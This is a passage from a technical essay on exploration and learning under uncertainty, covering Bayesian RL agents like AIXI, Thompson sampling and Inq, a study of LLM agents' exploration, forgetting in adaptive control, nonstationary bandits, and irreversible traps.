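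The same formula shows that one failed try is enough to end exploration at any step from 9 on, not just at step 100. A more patient agent also stops exploring eventually, but later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula rules out further tries only after a failure at step 99 or later.

As in turn-off, the agent stops producing the data that could change its behaviour, but for a different reason. Turn-off happens because the controller looks only one step ahead, whereas the agent in the example plans over its whole future and already gives information its full value. Stopping is optimal under its prior, so a minimum input or an added test signal would lower its expected reward. The agent is also 99 per cent certain that there is nothing to find, while the cautious controller is still very unsure of the gain when it stops.

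### A prior that experience cannot correct

In that example, the prior gave exploration a fair chance at the start. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a prior need not do this. For any computable policy, however foolish, and any small number ε, there is a prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects the policy to bring in a reward above ε. This prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, still gives every computable environment some probability.

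The proof starts from an ordinary prior over all computable environments. Its overall prediction, ξ, is the average of the environments' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. The next step is to define another environment, ν, which behaves as ξ predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior gives ν a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2. (The weights of such a prior may add up to less than 1.) As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no observation is evidence for one over the other, and the agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) however long it lives.

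If the agent deviates, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so a deviation is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following the policy is worth more than ε by assumption. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that any deviation leads to permanent zero reward, so it will stick to a policy that earns 0.02 per step even if another action would earn 1.

The agent's forecasts of its own policy's reward still converge on the truth, but its forecasts for other policies need not. World models trained on one expert's recordings have the same weakness. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for every bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns ⅓ on average, so a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on that policy, even though guessing at random would earn ½.

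The construction depends on deterring the agent with permanent punishment, so it fails in two cases. An agent that cares only about the next reward predicts sequences well under any of these priors, because later punishment can't deter it. The construction also fails in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the present state determines the odds of what follows and there is a way back from every state. No deviation there can be punished forever, and a Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon keeps growing learns to act optimally.

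Leike and Hutter consider such a prior unnatural, but they found no good way to exclude it. The prior depends on the choice of programming language, because the language determines how long each program is. For pure prediction this choice hardly matters, because changing the language alters the number of errors by at most a constant. For an agent that acts, no such guarantee exists. Requiring a language that can run ordinary programs at little extra length would not exclude the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, because its language needs only seven extra bits to run them. The requirement would also leave an arbitrary choice about which language counts as ordinary.

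### Agents that never quite stop exploring

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed two standards for success in such a class. Both use the agent's shortfall at each step, which is the difference between the best value it could still achieve from its present position and the value its policy will achieve. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall averaged over its life so far tends to zero, so it can keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough. For example, an agent that runs an experiment that loses reward at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can meet the weak standard, since it runs only 20 in the first million steps, but not the strong one, because the shortfall returns with each experiment.

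Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard. Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, and the result covers every Bayesian agent whose prior is fixed in advance. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Some computable environment then matches everything the agent will ever see but offers a large reward for actions it will never take.

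Lattimore and Hutter used a similar argument to show that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal. In their example, one button gives a reward of ½ and another gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of presses on the second button, because each run lowers its value by a fixed share. In another environment, which differs only after that point, one long run on the second button unlocks a reward of 1 for ever. The agent never makes that run, so it never discovers the difference, and its shortfall stays at ¼ or more. For geometric discounting, they found a weakly optimal policy that explores in random bursts of slowly increasing length, but no computer could run it. If an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, sometimes no policy can meet even the weak standard.

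The argument about deterministic policies doesn't apply to an agent that explores at random times. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t does so only about 14 times in the first million steps, but it never stops for good, so there is no final exploration after which a reward could be hidden. Such a fixed schedule still isn't enough for all computable environments, because it can miss events that are observable only at extremely rare moments. Better designs base exploration on what the agent still has to learn.

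Thompson sampling does this indirectly. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts as if it were the true one for the length of its horizon, and then draws again. The true environment keeps a positive probability, so the agent goes on drawing it. Whenever the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it tests the prediction and finds it false. In the two-action example, suppose the risky action fails at step 100 and the agent has not tried it again by step 1,000. Each draw then has about a 0.9 per cent chance of producing an environment in which the action already succeeds, and if it does, the agent will try the action. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proved that the expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment of the class. The paper's guarantee on total regret also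 requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

BayesExp acts like AIXI until the information it could expect to gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. It then spends a whole horizon taking the actions it expects to change its beliefs most. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so these bursts of exploration become rare. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal.

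*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, the first agent shown to meet the strong standard for all computable environments, including random ones. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length. The probability that it takes the next step of an expedition is proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, up to a cap that is lower for longer expeditions. Inq never commits to a whole expedition, so a ten-step expedition requires ten separate random decisions to continue. If it did commit, long expeditions would repeatedly make its value collapse. The proof requires a horizon that does not keep growing, as with geometric discounting.

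These agents do better than AIXI in the limit because they explore even when exploring is not optimal under the Bellman equation. By their own priors, they give up more expected reward than the information is worth, much as a controller does when it adds test noise by a fixed rule. In return, they are guaranteed to do well eventually, but not by any particular time. Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates of convergence are probably impossible for such large classes. The lock example shows why, since for any deadline some code is too long to find in time. Leike and Hutter also point out that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved in their 2020 paper that asymptotically optimal agents in dangerous environments end up destroyed or incapacitated, and they call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

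### Agents with learned priors

Real agents start from prior knowledge rather than a list of all possible programs. A language-model agent has learned from a huge amount of text that drawers open, that commands have help pages and that people write down codes near the locks they belong to. The environments it considers likely therefore share a lot of structure, and it can learn from one observation about many things it has not tried. This is a good reply to the results above, because several of them depend on environments designed to defeat a particular agent, and a sensible learned prior would give those environments very little weight.

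But an agent that expects to know its surroundings already may not explore them. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) calls this premature exploitation and measures it in three text-based simulations: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and TextCraft (making objects from recipes the agent has to discover). The researchers used each simulator's internal data to list the places, objects and possible operations that a competent explorer should find. They gave each agent up to 100 steps to explore without a task and recorded the share of the list it found. Each agent then wrote a summary of what it had learned, and a fixed second agent, Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks with that summary in its prompt.

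| Explorer | Average coverage (%) | Change in the second agent's success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |

Training on tasks alone made both Qwen models explore less. In one recorded run, a task-trained model looked around a bedroom once, output that it was done, and generated a general description of how household simulations work, including a statement that it needed to explore.

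The negative numbers are more surprising, because free information can't lower an ideal Bayesian agent's expected reward. The agent could always act as it would have without the information. The exploration here was free, since it used none of the steps allowed for the task, yet summaries from the weaker explorers reduced success. The reductions are small, and the reported spread in a related test on ALFWorld was between about one and two points, so no single figure is strong evidence. Still, all fifteen results for the five open-source explorers are negative, though they share a baseline. Ye and colleagues attribute the reductions to incomplete or noisy summaries, which distract the second agent. Coverage alone doesn't predict the harm, because task training lowered Qwen3-4B's coverage but also made its summaries less damaging.

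Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, explored well without special training, so poor exploration is not a fixed trait of language models. Ye and colleagues also showed that smaller models can learn to explore well. Their training method runs eight attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It scores task attempts by success and exploration attempts by coverage, with five task attempts for every exploration attempt.

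After training on tasks alone, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 73.9 per cent of tasks on average, and 73.5 per cent if it explored first. After mixed training the figures were 77.2 and 79.5, so more than half of the improvement came without a separate exploration phase. The researchers' study of failed runs on tasks suggests why. The model trained on tasks alone repeated actions in 63.4 per cent of cases and never recovered from an error, while the model with mixed training repeated actions in 24.9 per cent and recovered in 20.1 per cent. The mixed-training model had apparently learned to treat a failed action as evidence about the environment. Too much exploration in training reduced success. On ALFWorld, training with five exploration attempts for every task attempt gave 79.5 per cent success, against 90.5 for the best mixture, and exploring first lowered the 79.5 to 73.2.

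The study also tested how well agents coped when their expectations were wrong. In altered versions of ALFWorld, a mug that is usually on the kitchen counter might be in a bedroom drawer, or a container that usually starts open might be closed. Performance fell a lot for the agent trained on tasks alone, and least for the agent with mixed training that explored first. These simulations are a favourable setting, though, because they are small enough for a program to list everything worth finding, and agents can look around without penalty. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are often too large to explore fully in advance, so a deployed agent would again need its prior to decide what to look at.

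### When the prior decides the answer

In the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant said there is little to say in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore, because "it all depends on its prior". This dependence was mild on the small plant, where the prior influenced the controller's first input but a few strong readings outweighed it.

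In the two-action example, by contrast, one more try of the risky action is worthwhile only if the probability that it now yields a reward is above 1 in 11. Under the prior used by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, that probability is never more than 1 in 103 after the failure at step 100. Suppose another designer thought that such rewards often begin around step 200 and chose a prior that puts the probability at 1 in 5 by then. An agent with that prior should try again. Both agents have seen the same rewards and use the same formula, and nothing in their experience favours one prior over the other.

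A value-of-information calculation is still useful here because it identifies the belief that determines the decision. A person who learns that the decision depends on whether a probability is above or below 1 in 11 can look for other evidence, such as how similar systems have behaved. The calculation can't provide that evidence, and an agent that trusts its own estimate has no reason to look for it. Developers can at least test a learned prior from outside, as Ye and colleagues did when they moved the mug and watched whether the agent looked for it.

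## When the environment keeps changing

The small plant y = b u + noise had a fixed gain, so a reading from a thousand steps earlier was as useful as the latest one. Real plants change as they wear, warm up and carry different loads. Control engineers have long dealt with this by designing estimators that give less weight to older readings.

### Forgetting old readings

The usual estimator is recursive least squares. It chooses the parameters that give the smallest sum of squared errors over all readings so far, and revises them after each new one. To make it forget, an engineer sets a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1, and the estimator multiplies the weight of every old reading by λ at each step. On the small plant, where p is the variance of the gain, this gives

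1 / (new p) = λ/p + u².

Suppose the input is always 1 and λ is also 1, so the estimator forgets nothing. After 1,000 readings, the next one moves the estimate by only about a thousandth of the difference between them. If the gain then jumps from 1 to 2, the estimate needs another 1,000 readings to reach 1.5. With λ = 0.99, the estimate covers 63 per cent of the jump in 100 readings, but it effectively averages over only the last hundred or so, so noise never stops disturbing it. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, report that performance is often extremely sensitive to λ, and that engineers typically find a value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error. Those values correspond to memories of about 100 and 10,000 readings.

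The best length of memory depends on how fast the plant changes. Suppose the gain takes a random step of variance q between readings, and the controller averages the last n readings at an input of 1. Noise contributes 1/n to the error variance. Drift contributes about nq/3, because the gain has changed since the older readings were taken. The sum is smallest at n = √(3/q). For q = 0.01, that is about 17 readings, with an error variance of 0.115. For q = 1, it is fewer than two readings, so the controller can hardly average at all. This is why the working rule is that identification must be faster than the plant's variation. The plant has to stay nearly the same while the controller collects enough readings.

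Forgetting causes trouble when the input stops varying. With u = 0 and λ = 0.99, the variance of the gain doubles every 69 steps, and after 1,000 steps it has grown by a factor of 23,000. A little noise can then move the estimate a long way. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) calls this estimator windup. Windup contributed to bursting. Goel and colleagues show windup beginning in a two-parameter model whose input is a sum of three sinusoids for 2,500 steps and then stays at 1. With λ = 0.9, the information about one combination of the parameters shrinks to zero after the switch.

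Their remedy is to forget only in the directions in which new data arrive. If new data depend on the sum of two parameters but not their difference, the estimator discounts old information about the sum but not about the difference. This prevents windup, but the estimator's uncertainty about the difference doesn't grow, even though the difference may have changed too.

### What drift demands of the input

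A dual controller can include the drift in its beliefs. Each measurement reduces the variance as before, and then the drift adds q:

new variance = p/(1 + u²p) + q.

To hold the variance at p before every measurement, the controller needs an input with

u² = q / (p(p − q)).

The table gives the input that holds the variance at 0.1.

| Drift variance per step, q | Input needed at every step |
|---|---|
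| 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 |
| 0.09 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 or more | none is large enough |

For q = 0.01, u² is about 1.1 at every step. The last row follows because, even after a perfect measurement, the variance is q by the next step.

Ordinary control may supply this input anyway. If the gain is near 1 and the target is 1, the controller uses an input of about 1, and the variance settles near 0.105 without deliberate probing. But if the target stays at 0 for a long time, the ordinary input is 0 and the variance rises by 0.01 at every step. A controller that expects the target to change later therefore has a reason to probe at intervals, however well it learned the gain at the start.

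Wieland (1999), in *Learning and Control*, reached a similar conclusion about economic policy, using the example of a central bank that does not know how strongly its actions affect the economy when the strength of that effect varies. In the preliminary findings, the decision maker was willing to experiment repeatedly despite the fluctuations this caused. The incentive to experiment appeared to be largest when uncertainty was high but policy was roughly on target, because ordinary control provides the least information then.

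There is less numerical evidence on this point than the models might lead one to expect. In *Comparison of policy functions from optimal learning and adaptive control frameworks*, Amman and Kendrick (2014) compared dual, cautious and certainty-equivalent controllers on Beck and Wieland's model, in which the gain follows a random walk. But the parameter values they took from the original work set the variance of that random walk to zero, so the gain in their comparison is unknown but fixed. They found the zero variance surprising and wondered whether they had misread Beck and Wieland's paper.

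Drift is worst for the cautious controller. At m = 0.1 and p = 1, its input of 0.099 reduces the variance from 1 to about 0.990, and a drift of 0.01 brings it back to 1.000. Substituting the cautious input u = m/(m² + p) into the update shows that one measurement always lowers the variance by less than m², though only slightly less when p is much larger than m², as it is here. So if q is at least m², the variance rises at every step while the estimate stays the same. Turn-off only made learning very slow without drift, but with drift the controller may make no progress at all. This supports Ritschel's advice to reserve the cautious controller for plants whose parameters hardly change.

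### When information goes out of date

Drift adds to the need for probing, but it also lowers the value of each probe, because the controller has less time to use the result. On the small plant, an input of 3 raised the loss by 8.5 at the first step and lowered it by about 0.65 at each later one. Suppose an unrelated gain replaces the present one with probability r at each step. Even if the controller notices each replacement at once, the expected total reduction in later losses is 0.65 × (1 − r)/r, which exceeds 8.5 only if r is below about 7 per cent.

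*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) describes a coin game in which both effects appear. The game is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards and its choices do not change the rewards available later. Here, the agent tosses one of two coins at each step and earns 1 for heads. It knows that the first coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. After each step, with probability r, a new coin from the bag secretly replaces the second coin.

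Suppose the agent tries the second coin, keeps tossing it while it lands heads, and returns to the first coin after one tails. The opening toss pays 0.5 on average and not 0.9, a loss of 0.4. Half the time it lands heads, and on average 2/r − 1 more heads follow, each worth 0.1 more than a toss of the first coin. Then comes one tails, which loses 0.9. The expected gain from the whole trial is

−0.4 + ½ [0.1(2/r − 1) − 0.9] = 0.1/r − 0.9.

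If r is 0, the agent never needs more than one toss. If r is 0.02, a trial gains 4.1 on average, and after each tails the agent should wait until a replacement has become likely and then try again. If r is above 1/9, a trial loses more than it gains, so the agent should never toss the second coin. As the environment changes faster, the right amount of probing first rises and then falls to zero.

Thompson sampling, which here acts on a fresh draw from its posterior at every step, does not take this into account. In the main version of the game, the first coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time and r is 0.99. Whatever the agent has just seen, at least 49.5 per cent of the time it draws "always heads" for the second coin and so tosses that one. Each heads earns a dollar, and Liu and colleagues calculate that the agent averages at most 75 cents a step, when it could earn 99 cents by always tossing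 the first coin. They also describe a game with many replaceable coins, only 1 per cent of them the heads type. With 500 coins, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of drawing "always heads" for at least one, so it nearly always tosses a coin that almost certainly earns nothing. As the number of coins grows, its average earnings fall to 2 cents a step or less.

Forgetting old data doesn't fix this. Liu and colleagues note that versions of Thompson sampling that use sliding windows, discount old data or detect changes still toss the second coin some of the time. These versions improve the estimate of the coin now in play, but that estimate matters only if it will be useful at the next step.

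Their own algorithm, predictive sampling, changes what the agent draws. At each step it

- draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards from the posterior,
- works out what reward each action should give now if that future were the true one, and
- chooses the action with the highest result.

For a coin that never changes, the drawn future reveals the coin's type, so the result matches Thompson sampling. For a coin with r = 0.99, the drawn future reveals very little about the present. Even if the previous and next tosses are both heads, the chance that the present coin is of the heads type is only 0.51. That chance is never above 0.99, so the agent always chooses the first coin and earns 99 cents. It does the same in the game with many coins.

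Liu and colleagues also tested rewards that change gradually. Each of two actions had a mean reward that wandered around a long-run average, and a coefficient γ set the share of any deviation that survived to the next step. Predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling over 1,000 steps in all fifteen combinations of γ tested, from 0.1 to 0.9. With coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9, it was also ahead throughout the first 200 steps, so it did not give up early reward for later gains. Their formulas show that the advantage arises because predictive sampling hardly explores an action whose reward will soon be different. With noise of variance 1 and no recent readings, the variance of its draws is 56 per cent of Thompson sampling's for γ = 0.9, and 0.5 per cent for γ = 0.1. Liu and colleagues report that predictive sampling also beat three established algorithms that restart, discount old data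 or use a sliding window.

All of this is consistent with the dual-control principle. In the Bellman equation, information has value only through its effect on later losses, so an exact solution that included the replacement rate would not try the second coin. Thompson sampling fails here because it is a heuristic for exploring a fixed environment. Predictive sampling is also a heuristic, and its guarantee is loose. In the game with a 90 per cent coin, the guarantee is enough to show that it beats random choice only when r is above 0.78.

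Change also limits what any agent can achieve. In the linear-quadratic problems, regret grew like √T, so the loss per step shrank towards zero. But Liu and colleagues prove that in some changing bandits every policy has regret proportional to T, measured against an oracle that sees all later rewards. The environment keeps producing new uncertainty, so an agent has to keep giving up reward to learn.

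### Events that no drift model covers

All these methods depend on knowing how the environment changes. The controller needs q, and predictive sampling needs the replacement probability or γ. Liu and colleagues assume that the agent knows these values and suggest that it could estimate them from past data. This is reasonable for changes that happen often.

Rare events are harder, and the agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t can miss them entirely. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an environment whose dynamics are visible only at exponentially spaced times. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over an infinite life, the expected number of times the agent explores while the door is open is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, and there is a 29 per cent chance that it never does. If it has not done so by step 1,000, the chance that it ever will is below 0.2 per cent,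 even though it will go on exploring for ever.

Exploring more often helps only with this particular door. An agent that explores with probability 1/log₂ t would find it open repeatedly. But the agent could miss a door that opens only at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, because its expected number of successes again adds up to 1. A door like this exists for any fixed schedule whose exploration rate falls to zero.

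The clash between rare events and short memories also occurs outside artificial examples like these doors. An agent that keeps a firm's accounts, for example, might close the books once a year, after about 250 working days. With daily readings and λ = 0.99, last year's closing has only 8 per cent of its original weight when the next one comes. The forgetting factor that lets the agent follow gradual changes has almost erased what it learned about closing the books. A model with a yearly cycle would solve this, but somebody has to know about the cycle to include it.

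A new kind of event has no record from which to estimate its rate. If something has not happened in 1,000 steps, its probability could easily still be 0.3 per cent per step, because an event with that probability has a 5 per cent chance of not occurring in 1,000 steps. At that rate, it is 95 per cent likely to happen in the next 1,000. Probing can't supply the missing data, because no input today will reveal how a part that engineers install next year will respond. Once they install it, the true system is no longer in the model class, and the problems of misspecification return.

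### Worlds too big for the agent

An environment may also seem to change because the agent can't remember enough of it. Suppose a robot can store the layout of only ten rooms in a building of a thousand. The building is fixed, but the robot keeps coming to rooms it does not know, including some it has visited and forgotten, so it has to keep learning for as long as it moves around. The big world hypothesis is the general idea that an agent smaller than its world does best by continually adapting instead of settling on one final solution.

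*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) defines nonstationarity relative to an agent whose memory can hold only a limited amount of information about the past. An environment is nonstationary for that agent if new observations never stop providing information about the future that its memory lacks. An agent that remembered everything might find nothing new in the same environment. The paper's example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which a rule determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and its two neighbours'. The rule never changes, but with the right starting pattern the row can carry out any computation. The agent sees only part of the row and has to predict what comes next. Deeper neural networks made smaller errors, roughly following a power law, so no network size solved the problem completely.

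Kumar and colleagues impose the memory limit from outside. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive one from the agent being part of its environment. They model the environment as an unbounded computer that works by the same local rule everywhere, such as Conway's Game of Life, where each cell on an infinite grid changes colour according to its eight neighbours. An agent is a program running in a finite patch of this grid, so its memory is finite however large the patch is.

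The paper then proposes a goal for such an agent, called interactivity. Interactivity is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future observations and actions, minus the length of the shortest program that produces them when given the agent's past. An agent that always repeats one action scores low because the first program is short. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past does little to shorten the second program. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but follows from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable score has upper and lower bounds that depend on the agent's capacity.

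Nobody can compute these program lengths in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. The score becomes the error of a predictor frozen now minus the error of the same predictor if it keeps learning. A second theorem states that an agent maximising this score does worse if it stops learning. This is true almost by definition, since without learning the two predictors are identical and the score is zero. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with some other goal, such as keeping accounts, has to keep learning for ever.

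In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, so all the change came from the agent itself. Its predictor was linear. One version chose its actions with a deep linear network and sustained its score by producing a slowly changing wave. Making this network deeper helped a lot, while making it wider helped only slightly. The other version used ReLU units, and its score collapsed as its actions lost any predictable structure. This is an interesting result about learning algorithms but weak evidence about big worlds, because the experiments had no external world.

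The big world hypothesis describes errors of approximation, since the building doesn't change and the robot's map is simply too small. A sceptic could say the hypothesis only renames approximation error, but the remedy depends on how the agent moves through its world. Suppose the true relation is y = x², with x between 0 and 10, and the agent can store only a straight line. The best single line is off by up to 16.7. If x moves slowly, the agent can instead keep refitting its line to the most recent stretch. With a stretch of length 1, the error at the newest point is about 0.17, while the slope of the line goes from 1 to 19 as x crosses the range. Continual learning therefore reduces the error a hundredfold with the same world and the same memory. If x jumps about at random, recent readings are no better a guide than old ones, and the agent should settle on the single line. Kumar and colleagues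 also recognise that the best policy for a limited agent may converge when the whole history is equally informative about the future, but they set such cases aside as unrealistic.

For a dual controller, this apparent drift differs from wear in a plant because its speed depends on the agent's own movements. While x stays fixed, so does the slope, and the result of a probe remains useful. If the agent probes just before moving on, it measures a slope that it is about to overwrite. An agent that stores only one line also can't tell from its errors whether it has moved along the curve or the curve itself has changed. A developer can test this by giving the agent more memory and rerunning it in the same environment. If the drift mostly disappears, the agent was too small. If it persists, the environment is probably changing, and the agent will have to probe again even with the extra memory.

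## When a mistake cannot be undone

Every probe so far, however large its loss, left the agent able to try something else. On the small plant, an input of 10 had an expected loss of 101, but the controller then faced the same plant with a much better estimate. Some actions end the run, so the agent can't use what it learns from them, as when a robot drives off a quay to measure the depth of the water.

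A trap is a state or set of states from which the agent can no longer reach the rest of its environment. An ergodic environment has no traps, because the agent can get from any state to any other. A trap need not be bad, since the agent could be stuck in a state that always gives the maximum reward. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses the word only for states that make regret grow in proportion to time. In Kosoy's example, one action gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever.

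Small risks of ruin add up quickly. If each probe has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing ruin, an agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 probes (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and a 14 per cent chance of surviving 2,000. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 probes, the risk of each must be about 0.001 per cent. An agent that keeps probing forever at any constant risk above zero is certain to be ruined eventually.

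The loss also grows with the length of the run, which changes the earlier conclusion that probing adds little loss. In the linear-quadratic problems, test noise led to a regret of about 200 over 10,000 steps and 630 over 100,000. Suppose the noise also had a 0.001 per cent chance per step of wrecking the plant, and a wrecked plant added a loss of 1 per step for the rest of the run. The expected loss from wreckage alone would be about 480 over 10,000 steps and 36,800 over 100,000.

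### How guarantees assume traps away

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest hard case the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 on every step forever, the other to a reward of 0, and nothing indicates which is which. Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability q. Its expected loss over T steps, compared with always getting the high reward, is (1 − q)T if the first action is the good one and qT if the second is. At least one of these losses must be T/2 or more.

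Unlike the combination lock, this problem has only two hypotheses, and a single action reveals which is true, but by then the agent has nothing left to decide. No algorithm can do better without outside information. A dual controller still takes whichever action its prior favours, but that is a bet with no guarantee.

Most guarantees for learning agents avoid the problem. Some assume that the environment has no traps, and others that it resets at intervals, as a video game does. A third approach compares the agent's performance only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in Hell meets that standard whatever it does, since every action there is equally bad. Kosoy points out that a policy that walks into traps can still have low regret under this definition, and that algorithms that explore at random to achieve low regret eventually enter every trap they encounter.

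*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states a more careful version of the no-traps assumption, called recoverability. An environment is recoverable if the value an agent loses by following the worst possible policy for a while, then switching to the best one, shrinks to zero as the switch gets later. Whether this holds depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the worst mistake always takes 100 steps to repair, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps loses about 1 per cent of its value, and less if its horizon keeps growing. An agent whose horizon stays at 50 steps can lose all of its value. Geometric discounting fixes the horizon, so recovery would have to get faster and faster over time for the environment to be recoverable.

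These assumptions are reasonable for a game or a simulator. Kosoy's counterexamples are spacecraft and surgery, where one mistake may be fatal and a simulation does not reflect every detail of the physical world.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The cautious controller shrinks its input towards zero, but this kind of caution may not help with traps. It is safe only when the zero action is harmless, as on the small plant, where a zero input changes nothing.

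Consider a plant that runs away when left alone,

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + b u(t),

where b is either 1 or −1, the target is 0 and the input has to lie between −1 and 1. At x = 10 the plant's own growth adds 1 per step, which is all that the strongest input can cancel. Beyond 10 no input can bring it back, so those states are a trap. If x starts at 1 and the controller does nothing, the plant enters the trap after 25 steps.

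The controller doesn't know the sign of b, so its first input may push the wrong way. At x = 1, a full-strength push in the wrong direction takes x to 2.1, and the controller learns the sign and can then bring x back. At x = 9, the same mistake takes x to 10.9, where the controller can no longer bring it back. A controller that waits because it is unsure of the sign therefore makes its first push more dangerous and learns nothing about b in the meantime.

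Whether the zero action is safe usually depends on what people have built around the system. When a train driver lets go of a dead man's handle, the train brakes, and a stationary train on a signalled line is fairly safe. An aircraft in flight has no comparable safe state. A software agent that stops halfway through moving a payroll from one system to another may leave the staff unpaid. Before an agent can use inaction as its cautious choice, it needs to know what will happen if it does nothing, and it may have to learn this about its environment.

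### Why an agent that tries everything is destroyed

An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually perform well in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues proved that this requirement is disastrous where destruction is possible. Their theorem depends on one assumption about the real environment, which they call No Heaven: the agent's value never approaches the maximum. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't get nearly maximal reward for most of its horizon.

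The main step is a lemma that the agent must "try everything". Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, whose shortfall must tend to zero, always has a red lever within reach but pulls it exactly five times in an endless life. Imagine a second environment that behaves like the real one until the sixth pull and then gives a reward of 1 forever. A program for it only has to copy the real environment and count pulls, so it is in the class of computable environments.

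The agent never makes a sixth pull, so it has the same experiences and takes the same actions in both environments. In the second, the agent could always get a value of 1 by pulling once more, but under the No Heaven assumption its own value stays below 1 by some margin. This gap never disappears, which contradicts the claim that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. The same argument rules out any finite number of pulls, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this by induction to any computable sequence of actions, of any length, started from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

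Suppose some recurring situation allows a sequence of actions that destroys the agent with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent carries out that sequence again and again. Its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero. So with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or it eventually stops having such opportunities. For weakly optimal agents, the result is slightly weaker and concerns opportunities that recur with a positive long-run frequency.

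Cohen and colleagues call the loss of access "incapacitation". They admit that the word would not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. But an agent in the physical world that can't harm itself has usually lost a great deal of ordinary capacity. As mental hospitals know, they note, even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction.

This interpretation is less secure than the theorem. An opportunity counts as available only if its chance of success stays above some fixed ε, so destruction would also count as inaccessible in a workplace whose guard rails improve every year so that the risk from any action tends to zero, yet few people would call a worker there incapacitated. An agent could also meet the theorem's standard while putting off its dangerous experiments for a very long time, so the proof does not imply an early accident for any particular system.

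The result shows that asymptotic optimality is a bad standard to aim for. It is much weaker than low regret, because it ignores every past mistake, yet an agent that meets it is still doomed. Dropping the No Heaven assumption gives no real way out either. People could decide to give an agent the maximum reward for ever, and an agent that recognised this could stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues note that this would basically freeze its policy. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even where the assumption fails.

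### Declining the risk

The theorem does not apply to an agent that minimises expected cost under its own beliefs, since such an agent may stop exploring. The dual-control principle already counts ruin, because a state with no future reward has a value of zero in the Bellman equation. Suppose the agent's present policy has a value of v on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe leads to permanent full reward with probability q, to ruin with probability r, and otherwise changes nothing. It is worth making only if

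q (1 − v) > r v.

At v = 0.5 the chance of full reward has to exceed the chance of ruin. At v = 0.9 it has to be more than nine times as large, and at v = 0.99 more than 99 times, so an agent that is already doing well should accept very little risk of ruin.

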